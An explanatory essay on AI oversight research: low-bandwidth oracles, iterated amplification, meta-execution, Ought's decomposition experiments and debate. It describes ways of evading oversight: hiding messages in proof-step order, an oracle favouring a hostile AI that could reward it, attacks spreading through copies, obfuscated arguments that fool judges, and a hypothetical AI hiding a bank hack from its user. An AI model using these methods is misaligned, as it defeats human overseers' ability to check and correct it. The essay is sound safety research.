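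A simpler problem can arise with only one oracle and one answer. A participant in *Contest* had proposed giving the oracle a list of possible actions, written by people, and scoring the oracle by how well its chosen action turned out. Another participant pointed out that if a hostile AI is about to seize power and one of the actions would stop it, the oracle has a reason to recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could award it the top score once in control. The recommended action could be an ordinary sentence, and inspecting the list would reveal nothing wrong with it.

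### Messages hidden in proofs

A simple program can check a mathematical proof without anyone having to judge it, but a correct proof can still carry a hidden message, so longer answers aren't necessarily safe even in mathematics. One participant in *Contest* proposed publishing an oracle's proofs, on the assumption that a correct proof in a formal language contains no hidden message. Someone replied that it is easy to hide one by adding steps the theorem doesn't need. Even without extra steps, the order of the steps can carry a message. Twenty steps that can stand in any order allow 20! arrangements, or about 61 bits.

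Participants then looked for ways to remove this freedom. They suggested requiring the oracle to find the shortest proof and to prove to the checking program, out of human sight, that no shorter one exists. A fixed ordering could break ties between proofs of equal length. The oracle would then choose only whether to answer, though showing that a proof is the shortest may be much harder than proving the theorem. Another idea was to run several oracles and show people a proof only if all of them agree. But lying oracles might also agree if one lie benefits them more than the others.

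### Questions that suit the design

The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle have answers that people can check and that don't change when someone reads them. One entry in *Contest* asks whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area in a given period. "No" earns nothing, a wrong "yes" costs 1 point, and a correct "yes" earns 1/*p* − 1. If the oracle thinks the earthquake has probability *q*, then "yes" earns on average

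*q*(1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = *q*/*p* − 1,

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. With *p* at 10%, a correct "yes" earns 9 points, and the oracle says "yes" whenever it thinks the earthquake more than 10% likely. So the people asking decide how much risk justifies a warning, and evacuating a city doesn't stop an earthquake.

The design also suits finding bugs in software. The oracle names a place in the code and a type of bug, and experts look there and score the answer by how serious the bug is. For a million lines and four types of bug, an answer takes about 22 bits, within the size that Christiano finds pretty safe. The bug exists whether or not the oracle names it, but a short, true answer can still hurt someone else, because the reader might use the bug to break into another person's system. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises this problem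 for oracles in general, saying that if advice lets a defender sabotage an attacker, the two have swapped roles, and it is unclear whom the AI should help next.

An oracle can also point people to something that others have written. In one entry, the oracle looks for the most overlooked comment on a forum. Judges score that comment alongside a few random ones, without knowing which one the oracle chose, and the oracle earns the difference between their score and the votes the comment had received. The judges might read several pages, none of which the oracle wrote.

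An answer is harder to score when it is supposed to help people think. One participant wanted an oracle to pick the paragraph in a research plan that most deserved further work. Researchers would spend perhaps three months on it and then rate their progress. The participant admitted that this rewards apparent insight over real insight, and someone answered that this will remain a problem until people can measure real insight.

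### A moral question answered yes or no

"Should I move my mother into a care home?" can be answered from a list of two entries, and neither "yes" nor "no" is likely to persuade anyone to release an AI. Scoring the answer is much harder than limiting it. When a participant in *Contest* proposed asking an oracle "What is good?", someone replied that people have to tell the AI how to measure its success, and that scoring a definition of "good" requires already having one. Another participant proposed asking whether to release a second AI that people believed to be safe. The reply was similar. There is no obvious way to reward a correct judgment, so people might release an AI that merely satisfied the scoring rule.

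The man could rate the oracle's advice a year later by how content he is with the decision. But people often come to terms with what they have done. He might rate his contentment at 8 out of 10 after hearing "yes", because a confident verdict relieved his guilt, and at 7 after hearing "no". The oracle would then say "yes" regardless of how much his mother's wishes ought to count. Comparing the advice with a random alternative, as Armstrong and O'Rorke do with research projects, wouldn't help either, because he can make this decision only once.

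A counterfactual oracle could instead be scored on predicting what he would conclude after a month of thinking and talking to his family. On the rare occasions when the machine hid its answer, he would spend the month doing this and report his conclusion. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) favours ideas of this kind, in which an oracle predicts what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves. One entry applies the idea to the Irish citizens' assembly, whose 99 randomly chosen members heard evidence on abortion and then voted. An oracle would predict the vote and be scored only if the members never learned the prediction. The participant who suggested this called the vote a proxy for what a wise person would do and did not claim that society is always right.

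The same limit applies to the man. A correct prediction would tell him where his own reasoning would have led, even if he would have reasoned badly. He also wouldn't know the reasons for the verdict, so if his sister disagreed, he could tell her only the oracle's answer.

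## How would a human overseer work who sees only a few words at a time?

A low-bandwidth oracle needs someone to score its answers, which is hard when the question is moral or when nobody will know the result for decades. Iterated amplification is a way to train an AI on such questions using people's judgment. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as building a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, and report that it worked on algorithmic tasks.

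The scheme alternates between two stages, amplification and distillation. In amplification, an overseer receives a hard question, gives parts of it to copies of the current AI and combines their answers. If the question is whether a town should close an old bridge, she might have one copy summarize the inspection reports and another work out how long ambulances would take using the next crossing. In distillation, developers train a new AI to produce directly what the overseer and her helpers produced together. The new AI replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes each cycle as two steps forward and one back, because the new AI is stronger than the old copies but much weaker than the whole group.

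### How one bad input can spread

An AI that learns to judge as a person does will also learn that person's mistakes. If a threat or a trick makes the overseer judge badly, it will probably do the same to an AI that imitates her well.

A large group makes this worse. If one input in a million corrupts whoever reads it, and a million copies each read a different input, the chance that at least one copy becomes corrupted is about 63%. Saunders (2018) points out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that the first corrupted copy can try to spread the attack to the others. If copies can send each other messages of any length, it could pass on the argument that corrupted it.

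Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for making bad inputs harder to find. He measures an agent's security by how much work it takes to find an input on which it behaves badly. The task is to use copies of an agent that answers in a second to build one that may need a day but is much harder to attack. Each round should multiply the attacker's work. If finding an attack initially takes an hour, doubling that every round raises it to about 120 years after twenty rounds, while adding an hour every round raises it to only 21 hours. The distillation step is needed between rounds because each round would otherwise make the agent thousands of times slower.

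Christiano says this would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and the training process may add its own. He also notes that security amplification can't by itself protect an overseer from the AI she is training, because distillation works only if she can already judge that AI's behaviour. So it could keep bad inputs from corrupting the group, but preventing manipulation by the new AI would require another safeguard.

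### Passing on messages without reading them

Christiano's main proposal for security amplification is *meta-execution*, in which no copy sees the whole input. Each copy receives a short message that can contain pointers to other messages, and it can forward a pointer without reading the message it refers to. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide up reasoning, gives the example of a page with arrows for turning to the next or previous page. The reader can reach the rest of the book but sees only one page at a time.

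Suppose someone sends the group a forty-sentence letter and asks whether it contains a threat. The first copy sees only "a letter with sentences [1] to [40]" and the question. It forwards each sentence, unopened, to another copy. The copy that gets sentence 17 sees a row of unopened words and asks further copies about them, one of which might read only the word "regret". The copies pass their answers back up, and eventually one reads "the sender says that [x] will happen unless [y]". It asks another copy whether the reader would dislike [x]. If the answer is yes, it reports a threat without knowing what the threat is.

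The letter's writer controls its text, but the copies decide how to describe it to each other. They try to avoid descriptions that could corrupt another copy, so an attacker has to find a text that causes harm despite all of those choices. Handling every letter word by word would take a great deal of work. Christiano would therefore do it gradually, with one round of amplification breaking a letter into sentences and a later round breaking the sentences into words.

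### Why the pieces might be safer than the whole

Splitting a question helps only if the pieces are less likely to contain an attack. *Universality and security amplification* tries to show that they are, using a measure of complexity. Suppose Christiano picks questions at random, using many different strategies. If a question turns up with probability µ, its complexity is −log₂ µ bits, so a question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of ten bits. Familiarity matters more than length, so a well-known prayer could be long and still have a low complexity.

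Half the time, his strategy is to pick a random question and then one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. This makes common sub-questions likely to be picked. For example, "When did [a] happen?" comes up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression and when someone asks whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

Suppose that answering any question raises 16 smaller ones, and that 1,024 large questions, each with probability *p*, raise the same sub-question. Each of them adds *p*/32 to the sub-question's probability, since Christiano uses this strategy half the time and then picks this sub-question one time in 16. The total is 1,024*p*/32 = 32*p*, so the sub-question is 32 times as likely as any of the large questions, which makes it at least five bits simpler. If only 16 large questions raised it, the total would be *p*/2, and we couldn't conclude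 from this argument that it was any simpler.

Repeated splitting should eventually reach questions too simple to split further. If the simplest attack on a person is more complex than all of these questions, the group will break every attack into harmless pieces. Christiano is sure this isn't the right definition of complexity but expects someone to find a better one.

### The magic phrase

Christiano tests the idea on three weaknesses that a copy might have. In the first, a copy fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of it. Nobody in the group knows this, so they can't simply avoid the phrase.

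Under meta-execution, a sentence containing a harmful phrase would reach the copies as something like "[x] does not have the property [z]", and other copies would handle [x] and [z]. The group could work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the whole phrase. A copy might still happen to write the phrase in a message of its own. The copies can make this harder for an attacker to cause by choosing their wording partly at random. The attacker would then have to create a situation in which a copy is likely to use one particular unusual phrase despite the randomness, which Christiano thinks is probably much harder. He accepts that nothing will help if the harmful phrase is as common as "one more".

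The phrase may also appear by accident in a long computation. If each message has a one in ten million chance of containing it, it will turn up in about 10% of computations with a million messages. Taking the majority answer of five separate runs would cut the failure rate to about 1%. With ten million messages, each run fails 63% of the time, and taking a majority raises the failure rate. So the method depends on the phrase being rare enough relative to the length of the computation.

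### The unreasonably compelling argument

The second example is an argument that convinces people without giving them good reason to be convinced. Handling its words separately doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide whether the argument is sound. Christiano hopes the copies could do this abstractly. One of them would see "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and decide how to check that without unpacking all three. He thinks people can find procedures like this that are more accurate than asking themselves whether an argument feels right, but regards this as something to test by experiment.

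He also offers a test for whether an argument should have convinced someone. If you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly while knowing the source, and end up believing X, you might as well believe X now. An evaluation has therefore gone wrong if you wouldn't trust its conclusion once you fully understood how you reached it.

This suggests checking the record of an evaluation as well as the argument. If the record looks convincing but the conclusion is wrong, either a single step was faulty, such as a "yes" from a copy fooled by a misleading detail, or every step was fine and the checker was wrong to find the whole sequence convincing. In the first case, another round could split the faulty step into smaller ones.

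The second possibility could repeat at every level. An argument might convince a person, the record of their evaluation might convince them that they were right, and the record of that check might do the same, without end. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If such an argument exists, more rounds of security amplification won't help, because an attacker only needs to find that one argument. Christiano struggles to think of a plausible example. He also isn't sure that it would be an attack, since an argument that passes every check seems to convince people for reasons they would endorse.

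Selective evidence might be an example. If a prosecutor presents twelve true facts, draws only sound inferences from them, and leaves out a thirteenth fact that matters, every step will pass a check, and so will a record of the steps. A group could catch the omission by asking separately what evidence is missing, but only if some copy in the group can find that evidence without relying on the prosecutor.

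*Paul's research agenda FAQ* discusses a related risk: an AI could accidentally lead its user to extreme conclusions even though the user would approve of every part of its thinking. It describes this risk as potentially severe but not fatal to the plan. A brilliant human assistant might do the same, and more rational people would be harder to mislead this way. This is somewhat reassuring for a careful researcher, but perhaps less so for an ordinary user.

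### The broken intuition

The third example is a judgment that people can't break down. After thinking about some questions for twenty seconds, a person reaches a firm answer that they can't explain. Most such answers may be right, but an attacker could make an important decision depend on a bad one. Christiano imagines someone who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics, and gives an irrational answer.

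The rest of the group can still check an intuition from outside. Copies can ask the same question with different details, or look for reasons people might be unreliable about this kind of case. They can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. If a thought experiment makes someone feel that an action is extraordinarily important, the group can note this without acting on it immediately.

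These checks find errors that vary with the wording. People tend to like a treatment more when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die, and asking both ways would reveal the inconsistency. If someone gives the same wrong answer to every version, the checks find nothing. Christiano replies that it's then unclear why we should call the answer a weakness. He may be right about moral questions, since there might be no better standard than what people think after careful checking, but on factual questions people can give consistent answers that are wrong.

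### How little the overseer would see

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer that he thought readers were confusing. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input and of her helpers' answers as she has time for. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit applies to both the original question and every answer she gets back. She can still pass on anything else without reading it.

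The size of the set comes from Christiano's two thresholds, 10^8 queries as fairly safe and 10^30 as fairly unsafe. These numbers fit the measure of complexity described above. A query that turns up at least once in 10^8 draws has a complexity of about 27 bits or less. There can be at most 10^8 such queries, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. For 10^30 the limit is about 100 bits. Saunders converts both sizes into ordinary material:

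| What the overseer sees | 10^8 possible inputs | 10^30 possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

The last row implies about 2.6 bits per word, which would make the next word of a text about as easy to guess as the roll of a die. English is probably less predictable than that, so the safe size may be well under ten words. The safe size for a picture is certainly tiny, since even a small 16-by-16 icon has 256 pixels.

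Christiano thinks such an overseer could still help classify images. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters tried to convince a judge about what a picture showed. One debater might say it showed a cat because it had pointy ears, and support this by saying that two lines on the left side met at an angle of 60 degrees. If the disagreement came down to a single pixel, the judge could look at it. Christiano concluded that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a group of such overseers could follow the same claims in the other direction, from pixels up to "cat". Three informal rounds are very little evidence, and a real group would have to find the right claims for itself.

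### Replacing the overseer with a table

Because the low-bandwidth overseer can receive only finitely many inputs, people could write down her response to each one and use the resulting lookup table in her place. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

At 200,000 entries a year each, 500 people could write the table for 10^8 inputs in a year. A table for 10^30 inputs would take them 10^22 years. The shorter table could also hold several responses to the same input, so that a copy can pick one at random, as the defence against magic phrases requires.

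Christiano calls a simple table of responses to the billion most common queries an "impoverished overseer", and he expects it to lack abilities that a person has when they see a whole task. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, objects that these may include understanding what the user wants. Christiano hopes that the queries it can answer form a core of reasoning, meaning that a large enough group could use them to work out anything else it needed, including how to learn safely from outside experts. If amplification works well, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core that people understand explicitly, and otherwise it will use a messy one learned from people.

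Saunders thinks using a low-bandwidth overseer changes the nature of the scheme. An AI with a high-bandwidth overseer learns how to reason from people and picks up their common sense too. With a low-bandwidth overseer, people first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, which the AI then learns. He considers this a much harder problem to solve in advance, particularly for philosophical questions.

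### Four safe inputs in a row

A person remembers earlier inputs, whereas a lookup table responds to each input the same way whatever came before. If she reads four inputs from a list of 10^8, she has received one of 10^32 possible sequences, a hundred times the 10^30 that Christiano considers pretty unsafe. At thirty seconds per input, this takes two minutes. Oracle designers face the same problem when two five-bit answers combine into a ten-bit one.

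Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages, and a query as anything a person can ask interactively over a text channel, so both definitions cover whole conversations. His safe size is therefore best read as a limit on everything the overseer remembers, and a person could reach that limit with her first input.

The danger depends on who chooses the sequence of inputs. If developers shuffle the inputs among many people, an attacker can't easily get four particular inputs to the same person in the right order. Four harmless inputs that arrive by chance are also unlikely to form an attack, even if some rare combination would work as one. Shuffling would work less well against an attacker who controls most of the inputs and can send the same few repeatedly.

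AI copies avoid some of this, because developers can start each copy without any memory of earlier inputs. But the copies learn from responses that people wrote, and those people do remember earlier inputs. Someone who writes 200,000 entries in a year may judge differently by the end. If one entry corrupts her, every entry she writes afterwards is suspect. Developers could have several people fill in the same entries in different orders and then compare the results, but this would multiply the cost.

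### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even if no input can corrupt a copy, the group may still do harm. Christiano wants the copies to be corrigible, meaning that they try to help the user while keeping the user informed and in control. Suppose one copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. A second copy is then asked "Which behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions look innocent, but the description is only approximate, and the second copy has no reason to treat it that way. It may recommend preventing the user from interfering, because interference would lead to a worse result according to the description. In a later discussion, Christiano recommended asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, so that the copy takes into account that the guess may be wrong.

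A commenter responding to Christiano's prize for criticisms raised a more general problem. Copies that pass notes to each other can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker might therefore send an input that works as a program, which the group would run step by step, with each step looking harmless to the copy performing it. Computer security has a similar attack, in which intruders who can't add their own code make a program run pieces of its existing code in a harmful order. Narrow inputs might protect each copy, but Saunders suggested they could make such an attack on the group harder to notice, because no copy sees enough to become suspicious.

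### How people have received the proposal

Christiano later added a note to his account of security amplification saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly can't work. He had already written that the biggest uncertainty about meta-execution was whether it could work at all while preserving the copies' good intentions, and that even if it did, it would be hard to tell whether it had made the group more secure. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he writes that the scalability of iterated amplification seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

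In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky raises broader doubts. He writes that Christiano's replies answer some objections but seem to make other difficulties worse, and that he can't see one consistent set-up in which the whole scheme works. Saunders's comparison left him more nervous about the plan, though somewhat optimistic that further work would settle the question. He also warned that readers might find amplification plausible because they picture a high-bandwidth overseer, then count Christiano's optimism as further support, even though that optimism was about the low-bandwidth version.

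A low-bandwidth overseer may also make an AI system less competitive. Christiano wants safe AI systems that perform about as well as the unsafe alternatives, because otherwise people will use the alternatives. In a forum exchange, a researcher working on a related plan wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, and preferred some way of filtering out strange inputs. Someone replied that Christiano was 50/50 between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed them. The researcher's doubt seems reasonable, because breaking every task into ten-word pieces takes more work and loses some of the overseer's skill, though nobody in the exchange measured the loss.

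Interest in the idea has since faded. A commenter later searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution", found a single passing reference in three years, and asked whether people had decided the problem was unimportant or too hard. Someone replied that such proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy itself might not behave well.

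Christiano pointed out from the start that people could test much of this without any AI, by playing the copies themselves. He spent part of one summer trying meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about it. One experiment he suggested is to pick a simple idea and see whether a team can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone writes the inputs to bring it up.

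## What does an overseer who sees only fragments fail to understand?

Translators can tell from reading a whole sentence whether a rendering of a phrase sounds right, but they often can't say why. If someone cuts the sentence up and gives each word to a different copy of the translator, the copies can still look words up, but they lose most of this skill because the translator learned it on whole sentences. Christiano uses this example, but he proposes breaking tasks up anyway and accepting the loss of some abilities.

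In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argues that an overseer who sees only fragments would lack, among other abilities, a sense of what the user means and wants, which the whole plan depends on. He notes that when he tries to help someone while keeping them in control, he builds a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, uses it to work out what the request means, and then weighs the request against the person's values. He can't spell out most of this process, so he couldn't write it down as instructions for copies of himself who each see a few words.

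Suppose the man with the difficult decision about his mother writes a long letter to such a group, and one copy receives the sentence "She keeps asking to go home". The copy would naturally report that the mother lives somewhere else and wants to return. But people with dementia often ask to go home while they are in the house where they have lived for decades, and anyone who had read the whole letter would know that she had never left. The group could catch this mistake by asking where she lives, but the copy has no reason to suggest that because the sentence seems clear.

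Wei Dai expects mistakes like this because even noticing that a sentence has two meanings takes a good grasp of language and context. An overseer without that grasp reads too literally and doesn't realize it.

The group might recover the lost knowledge from outside, by studying texts and recordings or by asking people. Wei Dai objects that the overseers would then do little more than carry out literal instructions, so it's unclear why developers should use them instead of ordinary machine learning. The people outside also have the same weakness as the overseer. If the AI exchanges information with them in large pieces, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted judgment, but if it uses small pieces, they can't pass on what they know.

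### Is a misunderstanding a safety failure?

Christiano replies that these are failures of competence, and that his scheme is meant to prevent bad intent. He and Wei Dai argued over an example in which Wei Dai asks an AI to make him some money and it secretly hacks into his bank, not knowing he would think this wrong. Christiano counts this as a mistake, but the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew Wei Dai would otherwise correct it. Deceiving the user or blocking his corrections requires the AI to act, and Christiano thinks people can train an AI to avoid such acts much more reliably than they can train it never to misunderstand. As long as the AI stays correctable, its understanding can improve with each round of amplification.

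This reply works for mistakes that people can notice and undo, but in the example nobody can detect the hack, and an AI that doesn't know its user would object has no reason to mention it. Christiano thought that a competent AI would probably avoid this mistake, and that the mistake wouldn't be severe enough to stop people from correcting the AI later.

Saunders doubted that the bank example was a mere mistake. He thought the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then pursued it too hard. In his view, it should have known that rough models go wrong and asked a question. His example of a mere mistake was an AI that underestimates the police while working for a user who doesn't mind the hacking as long as he stays out of jail.

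Christiano also agreed that a small core of reasoning can't reliably detect ambiguities, but he hoped to find a core that gets better at it as the group grows. Wei Dai answered that the group would still need to recognize when a problem was beyond its abilities, which is hard if it has improvised its way of learning what people value. He thought the risk would arise early on, because the group lacks the feeling for human values that people partly inherit, and again later, because it might be worse than people at improving its own methods. Christiano wanted an AI that could at least discuss these risks coherently with people.

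Wei Dai later added a note to his post to say that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible". Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" and awarded it $5,000, the largest award in his *Prize for probable problems* (2018).

### Getting the skill from someone else

Christiano responds that the group can consult people who still have the lost skills. Copies who can't translate can hire a translator, provided they find a good policy for weighing the benefits of outside help against the risks. This moves the risks out of the training process but doesn't eliminate them.

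When Wei Dai pressed him in the prize discussion, Christiano said that a useful but possibly corrupting source is a problem whether an AI learns from it or only consults it. He doesn't think there is a general solution. Using translators safely, for example, requires reasoning about their psychology. He treats this as outside his project. His test is whether a trustworthy human in the AI's place would have the same problem, and a trustworthy human who relied on a corrupted translator would also get corrupted translations.

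That narrows the claim more than it answers the objection. Wei Dai pointed out that rivals who let their overseers see whole tasks would keep the skills. The scheme might then be unable to both stay safe and perform as well as the best alternatives. Christiano said he was trying to match particular training methods, not everything a rival might learn from people.

Wei Dai also asked what purpose the humans in a low-bandwidth group serve. He argued that if they can't use their natural understanding of other people, they are "human transistors" who carry out an algorithm by hand, and developers might as well program the algorithm. Christiano gave two reasons to keep the scheme. First, an algorithm might work but be far too slow to run, and repeated amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation of it. Second, a person who reads only short inputs can still respond in ways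 that no programmer could write down as code.

### Down to a single pixel

Christiano's picture game addresses the worry that a group can't recognize what none of its members sees. In the game, a single pixel can decide a debate.

A dispute about counting shows how a judge who sees only fragments can still reach the right verdict. Suppose a picture has 1,048,576 pixels, of which 500,000 are black and the rest white. A liar claims that 600,000 are black. The honest debater asks him how many are in the left half and how many in the right. The two numbers must add up to 600,000, so at least one is false, and the honest debater challenges a false one. They keep halving the disputed part in this way. After 20 halvings they reach a single pixel whose colour the liar has got wrong, and the judge looks at it. The judge has checked 20 sums and one pixel without seeing the rest of the picture.

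On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate, describes a question and its sub-questions as a tree. In a debate, two AI systems know the whole tree and follow one path down it to something a person can check, which is enough to verify a property of the whole tree. Members of an amplification group answer the questions in the same kind of tree, but have no opponent to point them to the weak spot.

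But the method needs someone who can break the question into smaller claims, and an honest debater who can tell at every step which of them is false. Both tasks are easy with black pixels. Identifying a cat is harder. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* points out that a process that builds up from edges and angles looks very different from human vision. It could recover the ability to classify pictures without recovering the knowledge people use when they look at one. In a dispute about whether the man's mother would be happier at home, it isn't clear which claims would be as easy to check as a pixel.

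### What no member of the group can see

An invented example shows how narrow views could make attacks harder to notice, as Saunders feared.

Suppose one business letter in a thousand is fraudulent. Three features (a new account number, a demand for payment today and a request for secrecy) each appear independently in 90% of the frauds and 10% of the honest letters. A clerk who sees one of these features should put the chance of fraud at about 0.9%, and a clerk who sees all three should put it at about 42%. If three copies of the clerk each see one feature, all three will let the letter through unless another copy combines their reports. The group can combine warning signs that someone anticipated, so an attacker would look for a combination that nobody did.

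In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects more broadly that good intentions can't guide a system if none of the people in it sees which actions have which consequences. He recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass each other's phone numbers around, with no idea of the whole. They resemble the person in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, who speaks only English but follows written rules so well that the whole system can answer in Chinese, although the person understands none of it. Even if that person could break the rules whenever they disapproved, they wouldn't know when to.

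Yudkowsky imagines a series of people who start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some smarter program.

Christiano replied that a system becomes harmful because of particular pressures inside it, such as a search for whatever scores highest, not simply from being made of parts. He hopes to add ability in stages without adding those pressures. He agreed that well-meaning members can carry out a harmful search without intending to, and that his plan fails if they do. He thought the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he suggested finding simple tasks on which they disagreed and testing them.

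### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, researchers working with Ought ran a relay in which programmers took turns on a shared problem. Each had ten minutes to read the problem, the notes and the code so far, and to add something. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that checks answers automatically. The researchers estimated that a player would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

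The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. If the estimate is right, people working alone could have solved at least 32 in that time. The researchers warn against comparing the two directly, because the relays left most of the problems unsolved and the players might have got better with practice. They conclude that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

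The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program and find the bug. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. Things went well when an earlier player had left a piece of work that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

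These players could read anything they had time for, so they had far more information than an overseer who sees ten words. But their task was also harder than answering a small question, because they had to work out for themselves how to divide the problem.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

A second experiment, by Ought (2020), came closer to the low-bandwidth overseer. Someone read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". They then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. Another reader added quotations that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

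Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim performed at chance. With subclaims and quotations, the step-by-step method passed ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were correct. With quotations but no subclaims, the figure was 65%.

Even 69% overstates how well the method did, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. That rule let the most sceptical judge of each step decide. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so other rules gave different results. Under a rule that passed a step if its 25th-percentile estimate was above 50%, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. It got 21 of 49 claims wrong, which is only slightly better than chance.

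Several of the errors look like what Wei Dai predicted. One false claim said that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations from Ebert's review called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Ebert meant adults who behave childishly, and a reader of the full review could tell this from details such as one character's college degree. But those details were scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the person arguing against the claim had room for about 200. Someone who saw only the quotations would think the claim more likely true than not, while someone who had read the review would give it less than a 10% chance.

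In eight of the nine arguments that wrongly passed, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. The opponent couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the text and missing evidence can't be quoted. Ought suggests letting opponents write explanations, which would probably have fixed some of these cases.

True claims failed for a related reason. One review praises a film by describing, over a long paragraph, how its decent heroine puts up with one small cruelty after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence gives much evidence of whether the film is good. Ought hoped to handle such cases with larger arguments made of smaller steps, but hadn't yet tested this.

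### Flaws that nobody can locate

Ought's judges had short arguments of about four steps each. Longer arguments have a worse problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges.

Some of the tricks Barnes and Christiano encountered depend on a judge who follows only one path through the argument. A dishonest debater can make several true claims that together suggest something false, and the honest debater can't expose this by attacking any single claim. They therefore let debaters argue about whether the claims support the answer. A dishonest debater can also say something ambiguous and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, the researchers keep a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The opponent can question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate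 has moved on to.

Researchers studying debate found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the flaw is. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge because its factors are so hard to find. A computer can quickly prove that the number has factors without finding any. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two statements is false, but he can't say which without learning something about where the factors lie. If he could keep picking the half that contains a factor, as the honest debater does with the black pixels, he would soon find one. If he guesses,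 the debate will almost certainly end at a small range of numbers that contains no factors, and the judge will see that the dishonest debater's final statement is true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, since an honest debater could explain that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way. After ten choices, a wrong answer has about one chance in a thousand of resting on true subclaims alone. The debater needn't know which subclaims are false,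 and each sounds like something an honest person would say.

Honest arguments can look much the same as dishonest ones. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, they reached around 30 claims in each and had covered less than half of the argument. At the ends of the branches, the two sides often disagreed by very little, at most between near certainty and 96% confidence. A judge would often need to be 99% sure to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Ought's judges disagreed widely about single steps, so they couldn't have been nearly that precise.

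Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would be likely to find its flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single bad one ruins it. Someone who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, so finding nothing wrong is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If it took at least 100 bad steps to ruin the argument, the same 20 checks would expose a ruined one about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way.

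They think the problem may also limit iterated amplification. A group of overseers can divide a question into sub-questions that sound reasonable but no copy of the model knows how to answer. The copies will still give plausible answers, and whoever combines them may not be able to tell the result from a sound one. Experts often know that something is true through experience and a feel for their subject. The explicit argument that a layperson could check may be far longer than the experts' own reasoning, with errors that the experts couldn't find.

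### Making the debater point to the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then choose one subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

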